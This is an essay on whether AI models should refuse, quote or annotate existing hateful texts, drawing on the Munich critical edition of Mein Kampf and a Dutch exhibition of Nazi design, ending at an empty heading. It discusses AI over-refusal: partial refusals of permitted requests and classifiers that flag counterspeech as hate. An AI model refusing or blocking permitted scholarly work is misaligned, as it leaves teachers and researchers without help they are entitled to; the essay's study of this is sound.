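# Should AI models annotate extremist and hateful source texts instead of refusing them?

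## Refusing, quoting and annotating a hateful text

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer many questions about texts that other people wrote. Some of these texts are hateful, including party propaganda, terrorists' manifestos, recorded speeches and antisemitic pamphlets. Historians and archivists have worked with these documents for decades and rarely provide them without comment. Some publish critical editions, which add an introduction, a record of the text's variants, and notes that correct and explain it. Historians in Munich did this for Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. Researchers disagree about whether a model asked for a hateful document should refuse, reproduce it, or attempt something like the editor's job in a few seconds.

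The disagreement concerns source material, meaning a hateful or extremist document, speech, film or image that already exists. Requests for new propaganda raise a different problem, because the model would be writing the propaganda itself instead of adding one more copy of, say, a recruiting leaflet from 1936. Companies draw this line too. OpenAI's rules, for example, let a model translate or summarize some user-supplied content that it may not write itself. The distinction can be unclear when a request starts from an existing text, but a model that "updates" an old speech for today's readers or writes the next chapter of a manifesto is writing new propaganda.

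### Six possible answers

Suppose a teacher preparing a lesson on propaganda asks a model for a passage from a 1930s Nazi school reader and an explanation of what it taught children to believe. The model could respond in at least six ways.

| Answer | What the teacher receives |
|---|---|
| Refusal | A statement that the model will not help, or an error message from a filter |
| Description only | An account of the passage's story, target and purpose, with none of its wording |
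| Short quotation with framing | A sentence or two of the original, inside an account of who wrote it, for whom, and what is false in it |
| Full text with notes | The whole passage, with comments on particular words and claims |
| Full text with a one-line label | The whole passage under a heading such as "Nazi propaganda, 1936" |
| Bare text | The whole passage and nothing else |

The teacher asked for a passage, so describing it without quoting any of it is a partial refusal. It is an over-refusal if the developer's own rules would have allowed the whole request. Contextualized output gives some or all of the source material together with framing, notes or rebuttal, so it includes both a short quotation with framing and a full text with notes. The one-line label barely qualifies, because it identifies the passage without correcting anything in it. A pupil learns that the Nazis made a claim,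 but not why the claim is false or why a child might have believed it.

Describing a hateful text instead of quoting it also has a drawback, because a class that wants to see how a schoolbook slips hatred into an ordinary reading exercise needs to read some of the exercise. But if the teacher does not supply the book, a model working from memory may produce a passage that no schoolbook ever contained. It would then have written new propaganda and presented it as a historical source.

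### Use and mention

The usual defence of quoting a hateful text rests on the distinction in the philosophy of language between using a word and mentioning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) illustrates this with "Jim went to Paris", which uses the name Jim to talk about a man, and "'Jim' has three letters", which mentions the name to talk about a word. Likewise, a man who shouts a slur at a neighbour uses it, while a witness who repeats it in court mentions it.

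Philosophers have not agreed on exactly how to define the difference between using words and mentioning them, and a speaker can do both at once. When a newspaper reports that a court found a law's wording "makes no sense", the quoted words convey both the court's opinion and its phrasing. A model does the same when it works a propagandist's phrases into its own sentences, and if it does this carelessly, the reader can be left unsure whether a claim is the model's or the propagandist's.

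The sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) drew a finer distinction in *Forms of Talk*, dividing the speaker into three roles. The animator produces the words, the author chose them, and the principal is the party whose position they express. A clerk who reads a deposition aloud is only its animator, so nobody in the courtroom blames the clerk for its contents. In the teacher's case, the model would be the animator, the schoolbook's writer would be the author, and the regime behind the book would be the principal.

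Transcribing a hateful text only partly resembles mentioning it. The transcriber chooses none of the words, but a transcript of a scanned pamphlet has no quotation marks or surrounding context, such as a courtroom, to mark them as someone else's. The transcript also reproduces the pamphlet in a form that anyone can search and paste.

Translation is more awkward, because a translator chooses words and so takes on part of the author's role. Mannoni (2018), in *Traduire Mein Kampf, un combat sans fin*, gives examples from his own work on a French critical edition of *Mein Kampf*. The French version of 1934 had translated *völkisch*, a term that mixed ethnic, racial and mystical ideas, as "racist". Mannoni also objects to translating *Judentum* every time with an insulting French word. The German noun is abstract, a counterpart to *Deutschtum* ("Germanness"). Hitler needed his antisemitism to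 look respectable enough to carry his party to power by political means, and a cruder translation would hide that. There are enough such choices that Baumgarten (2007) wrote a doctoral thesis, *Translation as an ideological interface*, on 11 English translations of the book.

*LLMs for Translation* (Tekgürler, 2025) is a historian's study of a model translating an Ottoman prisoner's memoir. Tekgürler calls it "debatable" whether translation counts as mentioning words rather than using them, but insists that translating and mentioning are alike. Courts, newsrooms and classrooms rely on translation to report what somebody else said, and testimony about an assault is useless to a court if the translator leaves out the assault.

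How the frame is attached to the quoted words also matters. Goodwin (2007), in *Interactive Footing*, analysed a recording in which a woman, Ann, tells a table of people about a tactless question her husband once asked about their hosts' wallpaper. She laughs as she speaks the quoted words, so quotation marks at either end could not separate her verdict from the remark. Notes on particular phrases are more like Ann's laughter than a preface is. They are also harder to remove than a preface, which can be deleted in one cut, although a determined user can still remove them.

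Software has often failed to distinguish using hateful language from mentioning it. Counterspeech, which opposes hateful speech, usually has to repeat some of it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) gave language models hateful statements and rebuttals written by human experts. GPT-4, then among the best models, mistook 20 percent of the rebuttals for uses of hateful language. When asked only whether each text was hate speech, it wrongly flagged about 9 percent of the rebuttals, which a moderation system relying on its answers would have deleted. Rebuttals with quotation marks drew more false alarms, though very few rebuttals contained them. The researchers then explained the distinction in the prompt, added examples and told the model to reason step by step. False alarms fell to 1.55 percent, while the share of real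 hate speech that GPT-4 caught fell from 80 to about 78 percent.

Those models are now outdated, and recent results are better but uneven. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) pairs sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English in Roman letters. The same slur is used against a woman in one sentence and condemned in the other. The best of the paper's simple classifiers still flagged about a third of the condemnations. A frontier language model labelled all 416 test sentences correctly, but it had helped to write the test, so its score is an optimistic upper bound.

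Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four commercial models in September 2026. One, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, mislabelled 27 of 173 texts that quote hate speech to challenge it. Its explanations acknowledged the quotation but still counted the derogatory words against the text. A model's stated reasons are not always its real ones, but if these are, the model detected the quotation and did not treat it as an excuse. A developer can settle whether quotation should excuse such words by writing a rule.

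### Who asks

Many people besides the teacher might send the same request. Historians want translations of sources in languages they read slowly or not at all. Tekgürler cites anecdotal evidence that scholars of the Ottoman Empire already use language models for this, and argues that a shortage of translated sources narrows what English-speaking students learn of world history. Content moderators need to know quickly what a post in an unfamiliar language means. Professional translators want a draft. Many others are curious about a name they saw in the news. Some sympathize with the text and would like a clean copy.

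A model can seldom verify who sent a request, and a sympathizer can claim to teach history. The response therefore has to suit everyone who might plausibly send the same request, even though their needs conflict. Notes help a pupil, but an archivist making an exact transcription wants them kept out of the text, perhaps in a separate column. A refusal leaves a teacher without a lesson but barely hinders a sympathizer who can find the document with a single search.

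### Three effects on readers

Whether annotation works depends on which outcome researchers measure. The persuasion effect is a change in how much people agree with a text's claims after encountering it. The normalization effect is a rise in their estimate of how many others agree. Respectability is how acceptable people consider the speaker or author. Researchers have to measure it separately because a reader can reject an argument and still come to see the person who made it as a legitimate participant in debate.

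An invented example shows how an annotated excerpt can reduce agreement with a conspiracy theory while making the theory seem more common and its author more respectable. Before reading, 10 percent of a group agree with the theory, the average member guesses that 20 percent of the public believe it, and the group rates its author 2 out of 10 for acceptability. They then read an excerpt with a thorough rebuttal. Agreement falls to 6 percent, a persuasion effect of -4 percentage points. But readers also infer that the theory is common enough to need a rebuttal, so the average guess rises to 30 percent, a normalization effect of +10 points. The author's acceptability rating rises to 3, a one-point gain in respectability, because a scholar took the trouble to answer the author point by point.

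This annotation would count as a success in a study that measured only agreement. Someone worried about what believers will say in public might disagree, since people may voice a view more readily when they think others share it. The rise in how common readers thought the belief was could also be harmless, if they had been underestimating it. Judging whether the normalization effect did damage requires knowing its sign, how common the belief actually was, and what people did next.

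### The case for annotating and the case for refusing

Those who favour annotation argue that a hateful text does most harm when it is read without commentary. Notes can supply facts the author left out and point out rhetorical tricks where they occur. On this view, readers who meet a refusal stay curious and go to a website that offers the bare text, or something worse. France in the 1930s is a partial precedent. Mannoni recounts that Hitler obtained the ban on the unauthorized French translation of *Mein Kampf* in June 1934. The publisher's son later estimated that 15,000 to 20,000 copies nonetheless sold more or less secretly by 1940. Pirated and "commented" versions multiplied, including a pro-Nazi presentation by a future collaborator, and Mannoni concludes that banning the authentic translation opened the way to political manipulation of every kind. Demand for the book continued despite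 the ban, but this does not show that the same readers would have chosen a critical edition had one existed. The pro-Nazi commentary also shows that context helps only when it is honest and accurate.

The argument against annotation is that it still reproduces the text. A translation can bring the text to people who couldn't read the original, and the user can delete the notes. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, argue that a model should stop when it meets harmful material in an otherwise harmless task. They cite a professional code that requires translators to refuse material that could harm the public interest, and the conviction for supporting al-Qaeda of a man whose activities included translating radical books and videos for a website. That man was not translating for a classroom, however,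 and the comparison is weaker for the schoolbook than for the paper's other main example, weapons instructions, because critical notes may make propaganda less convincing but don't make instructions less usable.

The worry that annotation dignifies a hateful text is harder to dismiss. Scholarly notes usually accompany books that deserve study, so adding them may give the text some of the same standing. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, note that the British government undertakes not to give extremists a platform, funding or legitimacy. But they themselves fear that extremist views will gradually become normal if models mention the key texts without proper commentary, which counts more against unannotated text than against notes. They leave open whether developers should remove extremist writing from training data or keep it there with context.

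### What different kinds of evidence can show

The two cases rest on factual claims, and no single method tests them all. The records of publishers, museums and archives show how experienced people have handled such documents, how much labour it took and who read them. They cannot show that annotation caused a calm reception, because nobody released the same book without notes to a comparable public. Laws and companies' written rules establish what a model may do, and researchers run audits to learn what it actually does. They send it a fixed set of requests and count the refusals, errors and notes. An audit can expose over-refusal, but it doesn't measure how readers react to the model's answers.

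Researchers use observational studies and experiments to study how people react to hateful material. An observational study might compare districts that a hateful broadcast reached with districts it missed. This can measure real conduct, sometimes violence, that no ethics board would let a researcher provoke. But the districts may differ in other ways, and such propaganda seldom came with annotations. An experiment avoids the first problem by randomly assigning people to different versions, such as an interview in which the host challenges an extremist and one in which the host does not. Any difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce then comes from the version they saw. However, experiments are usually brief, and most participants did not seek out the text, unlike someone who asks a chatbot for it.

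## The critical edition of Mein Kampf

In January 2016 the Institut für Zeitgeschichte (Institute for Contemporary History) in Munich published the whole of Hitler's *Mein Kampf* with about 3,700 notes. The institute wanted German readers to have an annotated version before anyone could sell them an uncritical one. Hitler wrote the book between 1924 and 1926, beginning in Landsberg prison after a failed coup. It mixes a flattering autobiography with party history and a political programme, and his publisher had printed about 12.5 million copies by 1945.

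### A ban by copyright

After the war, the American occupation authorities seized the rights to *Mein Kampf* from Hitler's publisher, and the state of Bavaria received them in 1948. In *The Significance of Mein Kampf*, Brechtken (2024), who helped direct the Munich edition, writes that Bavaria's finance ministry took charge of the rights in 1965 and refused every request to republish the text. Copyright expires seventy years after an author's death, so Bavaria could refuse until 31 December 2015.

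Copyright stopped new printings of *Mein Kampf*, but people could still own and sell old copies, as the Federal Court of Justice confirmed in 1979. The judges reasoned that a book written before the Federal Republic existed could not be aimed at its constitution. Baumgärtner (2016), in *Mein Kampf in der historisch-politischen Bildung*, a handbook for Bavarian teachers, describes the paradox that anyone could find the bare text online while scholars could not publish an annotated one. The institute asked without success in the 1990s to include the book in its collection of Hitler's speeches and writings. As late as 2012, Bavaria stopped the British publisher Peter McGee from selling a booklet of annotated excerpts at newsstands. Vollnhals (2016), in *Adolf Hitler, Mein Kampf*, a review of the edition, attributes the policy mainly to concern about Germany's reputation abroad.

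The state changed its mind because the copyright would soon expire. Its parliament commissioned the institute to prepare a scholarly edition and a shorter version for schools, and the finance minister provided 500,000 euros. In *Much was already mapped out*, a 2016 interview by the Goethe-Institut, Christian Hartmann, who led the editorial team, explained the concern that reprints, or annotated versions whose notes agreed with Hitler, might flood the market once the copyright ended.

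Survivors of the Holocaust objected to the plan. In December 2013, after a trip to Israel, Bavaria's premier Horst Seehofer withdrew the state's support. He later said that Bavaria could hardly ask the Constitutional Court to ban the NPD, a far-right party, while lending its coat of arms to the spread of *Mein Kampf*. The institute kept the money and continued under its own name, citing academic freedom. In June 2014 the justice ministers of the German states resolved to keep preventing unannotated distribution after the copyright expired. Vollnhals notes that they did not decide whether to act against an annotated version too, so the editors worked for part of the project without assurance against prosecution.

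### How the editors built it

The core team had at most five historians. They consulted specialists in fields as varied as human genetics and Japanese studies because Hitler gave opinions on so many subjects. The edition opens with an introduction of about eighty pages on how Hitler wrote the book, its language and how he wanted readers to see him. Each chapter also has a short introduction. In the lecture *Mein Kampf*, Plöckinger (2019), one of the four editors, recalls long arguments over how firmly to lead the reader. Plöckinger thought editors should show a direction without dictating the meaning of every sentence.

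Hitler's text appears only on right-hand pages, with the same page breaks as the first edition. A column in the outer margin records how the wording changed in later printings. The notes fill the left-hand page and the space beneath Hitler's text. Editors usually put notes at the foot of the page or the back of the book, but Plöckinger says the team wanted theirs on the same level as Hitler's words, as a second version of events. Others on the project called this layout an "encirclement", a military term that Plöckinger dislikes.

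The editors omitted only one part of the original, a roll of honour for sixteen of Hitler's followers who died in the coup attempt. They replaced it with a note explaining what it was and that they had left it out deliberately.

The notes do several different jobs, and some examples make the differences plain.

| Job | What Hitler wrote | What the editors supply |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correction | He was wounded during the Battle of the Somme on 7 October 1916 | His regiment entered the battle that day. A shell had lightly wounded him two days earlier, two kilometres behind the front |
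| Explaining an allusion | A passing reference to a master saddler | He meant Friedrich Ebert, the first president of the Weimar Republic |
| Origin of a phrase or idea | In a war for land, the plough becomes the sword | The line distorts Isaiah's prophecy of swords beaten into ploughshares, and a German agricultural scientist had used similar language in 1915 |
| Change between editions | "Our delay" in reaching the front | From 1930 the text reads "our arriving too late" |
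| Later consequence | Demands in the chapter on the state about who should have children | The regime's law of 1933 on preventing offspring with hereditary diseases |

The changes between editions turned out to matter least. The editors compared seven other printings and found small stylistic corrections, which means Hitler left the book almost unchanged for twenty years.

Notes on later consequences can mislead readers into concluding that Hitler had everything planned in 1925. Other notes counter this by explaining what terms meant at the time. *Rassenschande*, or "racial defilement", now brings to mind the Nuremberg Laws of 1935, which banned marriage and sex between Jews and other Germans. Plöckinger explains that readers in the 1920s would have associated the word with its use in a nationalist campaign against the Black soldiers whom France had stationed in the Rhineland. A modern reader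 who knows only the later meaning will misread the passage without realizing it.

### One note, step by step

Note 41 in the chapter on the First World War concerns how Hitler, an Austrian living in Munich, came to join the German army. In his telling, he petitioned King Ludwig III of Bavaria on 3 August 1914 for permission to enter a Bavarian regiment, and the king's cabinet office answered the next day. He opened the letter with trembling hands, read that he could report for service, and was in uniform a few days later.

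The editors give four reasons not to believe this. Only the war ministry, not the cabinet office, had the authority to accept foreigners. With war breaking out, officials are very unlikely to have handled a petition and delivered the reply within a day. No trace of the petition survives, although the Bavarian War Archive searched for it as early as 1924. And Hitler did not reach his first unit until 16 August, nearly two weeks after the supposed permission. The editors think he very probably presented himself at the nearest unit and it took him. They say it is unclear whether anyone overlooked his citizenship. The note ends by citing the archive file and the historical works it draws on.

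Without the note, few readers would doubt the story, which describes an eager young man and an efficient office and contains no hatred or theory. But Hitler was presenting himself as chosen by fate, and a king's consent fits that image better than a clerk's oversight. A general warning that Hitler often lied would make readers wary without telling them which passages to doubt, and software that searches for hateful language would not flag this paragraph.

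In *Hitler, Mein Kampf*, Wirsching (2017), who directed the institute when the edition appeared, calls it naive to say that politically aware readers can see through the book unaided. A reader can be politically aware and still not know which Bavarian office handled foreign volunteers in 1914.

### What notes cannot do

In an interview with Mund (2017), *'There was a hype created around 'Mein Kampf''*, Peter Longerich, a biographer of Hitler, pointed to the weakness that footnotes keep to the subjects the author chose. The Vienna Academy of Fine Arts rejected Hitler twice, in 1907 and 1908, but the book mentions only the first rejection. After the second he collapsed, and he ended up in hostels for homeless men. He covered up this period by writing about the city, its Jews and social democracy instead. In Longerich's view, an annotator who checks each of those remarks has walked into the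 trap, because the important fact is the failure that Hitler was hiding. Longerich grants that the editors could hardly have done otherwise, since everyone expected thorough notes.

Plöckinger says the team did try to point out what Hitler left out, including the second rejection. But a note has to be attached to a sentence, and an omission leaves no sentence to annotate. An introduction works better for this because it gives readers the facts before they read Hitler's version.

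The French edition, which Fayard published in June 2021, translates and adapts the Munich apparatus but relies much more on introductions. Plöckinger, speaking while the French historians were still at work, said that each chapter would open with about twenty pages of summary and analysis, followed by twenty to forty pages of Hitler's text. Fayard titled the book *Historiciser le mal* ("Historicizing Evil") and moved *Mein Kampf* into the subtitle. It charged 100 euros, compared with 59 for the Munich volumes, and bookshops supplied copies only to order, so that none would be on display. A Dutch edition of 2018, by Plöckinger's account, contained almost no explanation. Nobody has compared what readers of the three versions learned.

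The notes on the origins of Hitler's ideas have drawn the most serious scholarly criticism. In *Hitler's Mein Kampf*, an essay in the bulletin of the German Historical Institute London, Schieder (2017) complains that in many of them the editors link a passage to an earlier book as "reminiscent" without showing that Hitler had read it. He remarks that reading every book they mention would have taken all of Hitler's time. The editors connect one thought with the sociologist Max Weber, while conceding that Hitler probably did not know Weber's work at first hand.

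In *Mein Kampf*, a review for *History Today*, Umbach (2016) praises the same notes for showing how ordinary many of Hitler's ideas were in their day. The two judgements are compatible. A parallel in an earlier pamphlet is good evidence that an idea was in circulation, which is what Umbach and Wirsching care about, but poor evidence that Hitler took the idea from that pamphlet. Anyone who writes such a note, including a model, has to say which of the two claims it supports.

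Schieder's corrections are not always reliable either. The editors doubt that Hitler ever worked on a Viennese building site. Schieder replies that the story is presumably true because Hitler repeated it years later. But Hitler invented a letter from a king, so he could have made up this story too and repeated it.

### Sales and readers

The first run of 4,000 copies had sold out by the official presentation on 8 January 2016, and more than 15,000 orders had come in before the book reached the shops. In April it was number one on *Der Spiegel*'s non-fiction list. In *Critical edition of "Mein Kampf" set for sixth printing*, Mund (2017) reported that the institute had sold about 85,000 copies by January 2017 and was preparing a sixth printing. A fourteenth edition followed in 2024. These sales are surprisingly high for a two-volume work that runs to 1,966 pages and, according to the bookseller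 jpc's listing, *Hitler, Mein Kampf*, weighs more than five kilograms.

The institute said in early 2017 that, according to bookshops, the buyers were mostly teachers and people interested in politics and history, and that the far right was not prominent among them. Booksellers can describe a customer's manner and other purchases but can't know the customer's opinions. The editors also heard from readers directly. Hartmann was delighted by letters pointing out small errors, because anyone who finds a missing comma on page 1712 has evidently read that far. Teachers in eastern Germany told Plöckinger that pupils sometimes brought in old copies from home and wanted to talk about them. The teachers could now turn to the same page in the edition and show what was wrong with it. Both accounts come from people who had a reason to contact the editors, which a neo-Nazi satisfied with the edition would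 not have had.

Shortly before publication, Charlotte Knobloch, a former president of the Central Council of Jews in Germany, warned that legal distribution of such hatred would open a Pandora's box. A year later the institute answered that there had been no criminal complaints against the edition, no far-right propaganda campaigns, and no attempt by right-wing publishers to market the book immediately after the copyright expired. That is a fair reply to a prediction of public trouble, but it doesn't rule out that some readers privately changed their minds, since that would produce neither a complaint nor a campaign.

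The Central Council welcomed the edition as a teaching tool, while the World Jewish Congress had concerns. Plöckinger recalls that Stephan Kramer, then the Central Council's general secretary, attributed the disagreement partly to age. Kramer asked why the institute did not put the whole thing online. Older survivors found the prospect of seeing the book in a German shop window painful, whatever the notes said. Plöckinger does not claim that the editors had an answer to that.

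### Reprints without notes, and the free online version

Brechtken says that the critical edition left unannotated copies of *Mein Kampf* without a market in Germany, and Longerich agrees that publishers lost interest. But about half a year after the edition appeared, Der Schelm, a far-right publisher in Leipzig, tried to sell the book without annotations. According to Plöckinger, the authorities banned the reprint and courts convicted people involved in it. Plöckinger approved and thought the case had sent a signal to the far right.

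German criminal law on incitement to hatred, covered in a later section, therefore offers a second explanation for the quiet market. A publisher considering a bare reprint in 2016 faced both a well-known competitor at 59 euros and the prospect of a trial. Sales lost to the edition, fear of prosecution, or both may have deterred publishers. Outside Germany, where the edition did not compete and the law was often looser, new translations multiplied. Schieder counted six Italian editions on the tables of the larger bookshops in 2016, though all were reprints of a 1934 translation.

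In July 2022 the Institute for Contemporary History put the complete edition online, free and searchable. According to The Forward, Wirsching's reason was that the internet was already full of versions from dubious sources and ought to have a sound one too. The institute's own account of the project, *Hitler, Mein Kampf. A Critical Edition*, also presents the site as a counterweight to those versions. The team had argued for years about how to do it. Plöckinger said in 2019 that simply scanning the pages was out of the question because they wanted to make it nearly impossible to extract Hitler's text without the annotations. A determined person can still copy out the words or find them elsewhere in seconds, but the design protects casual readers, who would otherwise arrive from a search engine at a passage with no annotations.

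### Does a fine edition dignify the book?

The two volumes have grey linen covers, a large format and notes surrounding the text on three sides. Umbach writes that they look and feel like an edition of a canonical work, even the Bible. The historian Raphael Gross argued that this monumental design reproduces the grandeur of Hitler's rhetoric. Longerich would have preferred a plain final volume in the institute's existing series of Hitler's speeches and writings.

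Kiesel's (2018) review of the edition and the debate around it describes the objections of Jeremy Adler, a scholar of German literature in London and the son of a Holocaust survivor. Adler argued that absolute evil cannot be edited at all, and that treating *Mein Kampf* like a sacred or classical text gives it a status it must not have. He thought it perverse that the layout resembles printed editions of the Talmud. He also found factual mistakes in the notes and accused the editors of letting antisemitic perspectives slip into them.

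Kiesel replies that nobody can refute the first claim because it is closer to a profession of faith than to an argument. He is more willing to discuss the others. Adler faulted a note on shrapnel shells for leaving out the fuse, but Kiesel considers the note correct and sufficient. Whether any of the commentary has an antisemitic effect depends partly on how well readers recognise when it is summarising someone else's prejudice, which is again the problem of use and mention. Plöckinger disagrees with much of what Adler wrote but recommends it as additional reading alongside the edition.

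The editors had worried a lot about appearances. Late in the work, they abandoned a typeface after learning that its Dutch designer had been close to the Nazis, but after publication they heard that the cover was the same grey as a Wehrmacht uniform. Their main defence of the project is that it was necessary. Hartmann said that the book exists and asked what the alternative would have been. Umbach adds that the unusual form had a purpose, because the notes document how respectable ideas about national greatness could turn into a programme of war and murder.

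Vollnhals admired the edition but conceded the central objection, that so elaborate an edition indirectly ennobles any text, whether or not the text deserves it. He then asked what else anyone should have done. One possible answer is Longerich's plain volume, which could have had every note in a plainer binding. The objection is about making the text seem respectable rather than making readers agree with it. Researchers could test this by printing the same annotated chapter in a handsome format and a cheap one, then asking readers how seriously they took its author.

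### Who reads the notes?

The layout works only if readers look at the commentary. Wirsching promised that nobody could read a page of Hitler without also being aware of the editors. In the finished volumes, Schieder counted at least fifty left-hand pages with no more than three notes, mostly very short, and at least ten with none. Because the edition keeps Hitler's original page breaks in a clear block of type, a nostalgic or sympathetic reader can read only the right-hand pages and enjoy something close to the original. Schieder thinks the editors should have broken up the old pages and marked their numbers inside the text, as many other editions do.

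His essay's title asks whom the edition is for. Specialists need a strict account of the text and few explanations, while the general public needs many explanations and little critical apparatus. The editors tried to serve both, explaining, for example, that white and blue are the colours of Bavaria, which any Bavarian knows but a reader in Paris may not. Some reviewers found the result overzealous or even hostile to readers. Kiesel thinks the excess was unavoidable, because critics would have attacked any smaller number of notes as too few. Plöckinger admits that the team never settled whom it was working for.

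A filmed school lesson suggests how much can go wrong when readers are given a passage and left to judge it. Educational researchers in Frankfurt recorded the lesson more than a decade before the Munich edition existed, and Baumgärtner retells it. A teacher gave pupils excerpts from *Mein Kampf* and a task to guide their analysis, hoping they would condemn Hitler's racial doctrine by themselves. Instead, the pupils summarised the text. The teacher thought they were falling for Hitler, began to lecture them, and ended up scolding them.

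This was a single lesson, and the pupils may have been doing what the exercise asked, since pupils can summarize a racist argument accurately without agreeing with it. But the teacher could not tell whether they agreed with it. Baumgärtner's handbook suggests a more specific task, in which pupils mark the places in Hitler's text that the editors, in their notes, call untrue. A pupil who completes it has at least read the notes, but Baumgärtner reports no trial of whether it works better.

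### What the calm reception can prove

The worst predictions about the edition did not come true, which is some evidence in its favor. But its sales figures measure only purchases, and nobody asked the buyers what they thought of Hitler's claims before and after reading. Nobody can rule out that Germany would have stayed just as calm without the notes, since no comparable public received the book without them.

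The book might have done little harm even without the notes, since anyone who wanted the text already had it. Baumgärtner cites the political scientist Britta Schellenberg, who found that *Mein Kampf* is popular among young neo-Nazis but has limited appeal to them as reading. It is long, repetitive, and full of quarrels from the 1920s. A short modern manifesto written for the internet could have a quite different effect, with or without notes, so success with this book is weak evidence about the texts that worry moderators most.

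The sales do support the narrower claim that some people who are curious about a hateful book want it with critical commentary, and that an institution offering this better version can draw a large part of the demand. Tens of thousands of people paid 59 euros for the annotated edition when they could have downloaded the bare text for free. The claim holds even though novelty and press coverage must account for some of these sales and some copies surely went unread.

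### What a model could copy

A model can easily attach notes to particular claims, as the editors did. Asked for the passage about Hitler's enlistment, it could give the text, followed directly by a note that the cabinet office had no power to admit foreigners and that Hitler reached his unit on 16 August, with sources for both facts. Like the editors, it could also mark what is probable and what nobody knows, and say when it has left something out. Matching the density of the notes would be harder. The editors wrote nearly five notes for each of the original's roughly 780 pages, whereas a chatbot that prints a page of Hitler after two sentences of disapproval is closer to labelling the text than annotating it.

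A model could improve on the edition in one respect, by adapting its notes to each reader. The editors had to write a single set for everybody. A model can explain the Bavarian colours to a reader in Paris and skip them for one in Munich, or give a historian the textual variants and a pupil the background.

Much of what made the printed edition reassuring is missing from a chatbot's answer. The edition's weight and price discouraged casual enthusiasts, but the institute gave up both barriers in 2022, so it evidently did not consider them essential. The loss of named editors is more serious. Four historians put their names on the title page, and critics could argue with them about a particular note because every reader had the same page. Their work took years, and the Bavarian grant alone came to about 135 euros per note. A model writes its notes in seconds and may word them differently for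 the next person who asks, so no reviewer ever examines most of them. The audits described in a later section can only check a sample for accuracy.

The greatest difference is that a chatbot user can ask for the text without the notes, whereas a reader of the Munich volumes can only ignore the left-hand pages. If a user types "now the same without the comments", the model will probably comply unless the developer has decided otherwise. Refusing every such request would frustrate an archivist who needs a clean transcription, but granting them all would make the notes optional for the very readers the editors had in mind.

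Because *Mein Kampf* already has a good edition, a model can simply give a short excerpt, explain it, and send the reader to the free online version, which has signed commentary on the rest of the passage. The model shouldn't reproduce the edition's notes at length, because the institute holds the copyright. This approach won't work for most propaganda leaflets, speeches and manifestos, which have never been edited.

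## How museums and archives control access to propaganda

Most propaganda will never get an annotated edition like the Munich one, but museums and archives hold a great deal of it and have to decide how people may see it. Museums usually admit anyone and focus on the context they present around the object, while archives more often ask who wants the object and why, then provide it without added context.

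### Flags lying flat

In September 2019 Design Museum Den Bosch, in the Netherlands, opened *Design of the Third Reich*, which its organisers billed as the first major retrospective of Nazi design. It included the swastika, the Volkswagen Beetle, furniture from Hitler's chancellery and the films of Leni Riefenstahl, the regime's best-known director. Such things are harder to annotate than a book, because a poster or a flag affects viewers at a glance, before they read the text beside it. The organisers therefore tried to weaken that effect through the display itself.

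For *Zo maak je een tentoonstelling over nazidesign zonder het fascisme te verheerlijken*, published in the newspaper *de Volkskrant*, Knols (2019) interviewed the makers of an exhibition on Nazi design in Den Bosch. The museum's director, Timo de Rijk, had told the display's designer, Dick Heijdra, that visitors should understand the material rather than experience it. Heijdra had once worked on an anatomical collection, where designers are tempted to light body parts in jars dramatically. For Den Bosch he wanted light that cast no shadows, with little colour or sound. He laid the flags flat in cases and put small objects such as daggers, magazines and SS handbooks in horizontal cases, which he found less confronting than upright ones. According to the art dealer fineartmultiple, the museum showed monumental films on small screens.

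The makers also limited the military items they borrowed, avoided collectors with dubious sympathies and turned down Hitler's personal belongings, although they did display a sideboard that the architect Albert Speer had designed for Hitler. De Rijk says in *Nazi design, from megalomaniac to kitsch* (Dege, 2019) that the museum could have had a wartime guillotine from Germany but didn't want it. The marketing manager, Maan Leo, kept adjectives out of the publicity. At her job interview, she had told De Rijk never again to use the words "beautiful" and "successful" about the Nazis and design.

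*Cameras banned at Den Bosch museum's controversial exhibition of Nazi design* (DutchNews, 2019) reports that the museum also banned photography, to stop neo-Nazis from posing beside swastika flags or pictures of Hitler. It hired extra guards and people to monitor social media posts about the show. The ban dealt with a problem that wall text cannot solve, because a photograph of a man grinning beside a flag can circulate without the museum's explanation.

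Eickhoff and Witte (2021) reviewed the exhibition for a Dutch history journal in *De fascinatie voor fascisme als historische les*. They thought displaying the flags flat worked well, because visitors could study the design without feeling its intended effect. But they also wrote that the dark, moodily lit rooms and the photography ban created an almost sacred atmosphere. Heijdra had aimed for restraint, but the ban, which was meant to prevent glorification, may have made the exhibition more solemn.

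Their main criticism concerns the history in the wall texts. The introductory panel presented the pursuit of purity as the core of Nazism and mentioned neither antisemitism nor the cult of the Führer. Other texts described a state that controlled almost everything from above and seduced the Germans through design. Eickhoff and Witte consider this picture a largely outdated product of the Cold War. Recent historians pay more attention to what ordinary people did on their own initiative. Visitors who read every panel would therefore have learned a theory that specialists had mostly abandoned. The museum never published the catalogue it had announced, in which the exhibition's makers could have defended their account.

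### Where the victims appear

Curators often place propaganda beside evidence of what happened to its targets. De Rijk had seen an exhibition in Munich end with photographs of piled corpses at Auschwitz, and wondered whether the exhibition in Den Bosch needed them. Behind a low wall, he showed design drawings of gas chambers and a military map of Warsaw. In November 1940, an SS officer had drawn a purple pencil line on the map to mark where the ghetto would go. De Rijk said that imagining what the officer was thinking made him go cold.

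Eickhoff and Witte object that this directs attention to the man with the pencil and leaves out the people inside the line. A critic for the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* wanted images of the killing, to unmask the rest of the material. Eickhoff and Witte accept that curators can disagree about such pictures, but think visitors needed the perspectives of more people. They suggest that the gate of the Buchenwald concentration camp would have supplied one. Franz Ehrlich, a Communist trained at the Bauhaus, designed it while he was a prisoner there, so it is both a piece of Nazi design and evidence of what the regime did to a designer.

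The strongest counterweight to the exhibits was a former synagogue six metres from the museum's entrance, with a plaque naming 293 Jews from the city whom the Nazis murdered. On their way out, visitors saw a text about the victims' fate on the window facing the synagogue. The reviewers admired the dramatic effect but thought the exhibition should have produced that change of perspective earlier. Visitors who learn about the victims only at the exit have already seen everything else without that knowledge.

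### The protests and the museum's answer

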